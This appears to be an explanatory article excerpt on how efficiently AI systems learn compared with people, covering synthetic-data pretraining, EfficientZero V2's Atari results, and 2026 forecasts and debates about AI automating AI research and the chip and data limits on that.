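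Another experiment shows that a model can get a good start from data that contains no facts about the world. Lee and colleagues first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple artificial rules. According to Knoche, the model then learned from ordinary text, mathematics or code about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one trained from scratch. The patterns helped more than starting with ten times as many tokens of web text did.

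Some programs already need very little experience to play simple games. EfficientZero V2 played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours and beat the human score in 15 of them. It learns a model of the game and uses that model to try out moves without playing them. But in *Private Eye*, a game with rare rewards and a lot to explore, it scored 100 points, while a person scores about 70,000.

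In a comment on Knoche's post, Byrnes argued that imagined practice should count as experience when comparing machines with people. People can't think through a game and pay full attention to the world at the same time, so their imagined practice replaces other experience instead of adding to it. He proposed a fairer test than the usual comparison between learner drivers and self-driving cars. A general learning program would spend the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then get thirty hours of driving practice. He said no known program would learn to drive this way.

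Knoche agreed that a few algorithmic ideas were missing. He gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. Even this more optimistic estimate involves far more than thirty hours of experience.

### Getting there without the better method

Machines may not need to learn as efficiently as people to do the same work. Patel observed in June 2026 that a person who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would never finish, but a model can do it and then serve millions of customers. If training costs £10 billion and the model completes 10 billion tasks, training adds only £1 to the cost of each. Knoche thinks AI could automate jobs rapidly even if it always needed a hundred times as much data as people.

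Training on many examples works best for common tasks, where developers can collect the examples in advance. It works less well when a job requires learning something that only a few colleagues know. Hassabis's definition of AGI also requires the ability to learn from a few examples, so a system without it would not qualify, however much work it could do.

### Machines that do AI research

Patel had treated AI's poor learning as a reason to expect slow progress, and early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. But he hasn't concluded that AI learns as well as people. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he said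 that GPT-6 could solve famous mathematical problems but "can't be my video editor".

He changed his mind and now thinks AI might find the better method. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI is already good at, because researchers can try many ideas and measure which ones work. For example, they could measure how quickly a program masters a video game it has never seen. People show that a high score is possible, and an automated search could use the scores to detect partial success. He also cites METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from its use of AI.

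Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave longer estimates in a 27 November debate with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI research would accelerate itself enormously within three years without many more chips or much new real-world data. Kokotajlo put that chance at over 50 per cent and expected data inefficiency to "melt away" soon after AI took over AI research.

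The supply of chips matters because it limits how quickly researchers can run experiments, even if AI speeds up the rest of their work. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for experiments to run. If AI made the first half a hundred times faster, the whole project would go only about twice as fast. The speedup therefore depends largely on whether small experiments are enough to find the better method. Sutskever told Patel that AlexNet needed only two graphics processors and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. But Patel replied that people recognised the transformer's importance only after testing it at larger and larger scales.

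Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that methods that help only at large scale would slow automated research, but expects the effect to be small. A shortage of data could also slow this research, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that it would delay rapid progress but not prevent it.

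Erdil also predicted that by the end of 2027, AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. To compare such a system's learning with a person's, its developers would also have to report how many hours of play it needed for each game.
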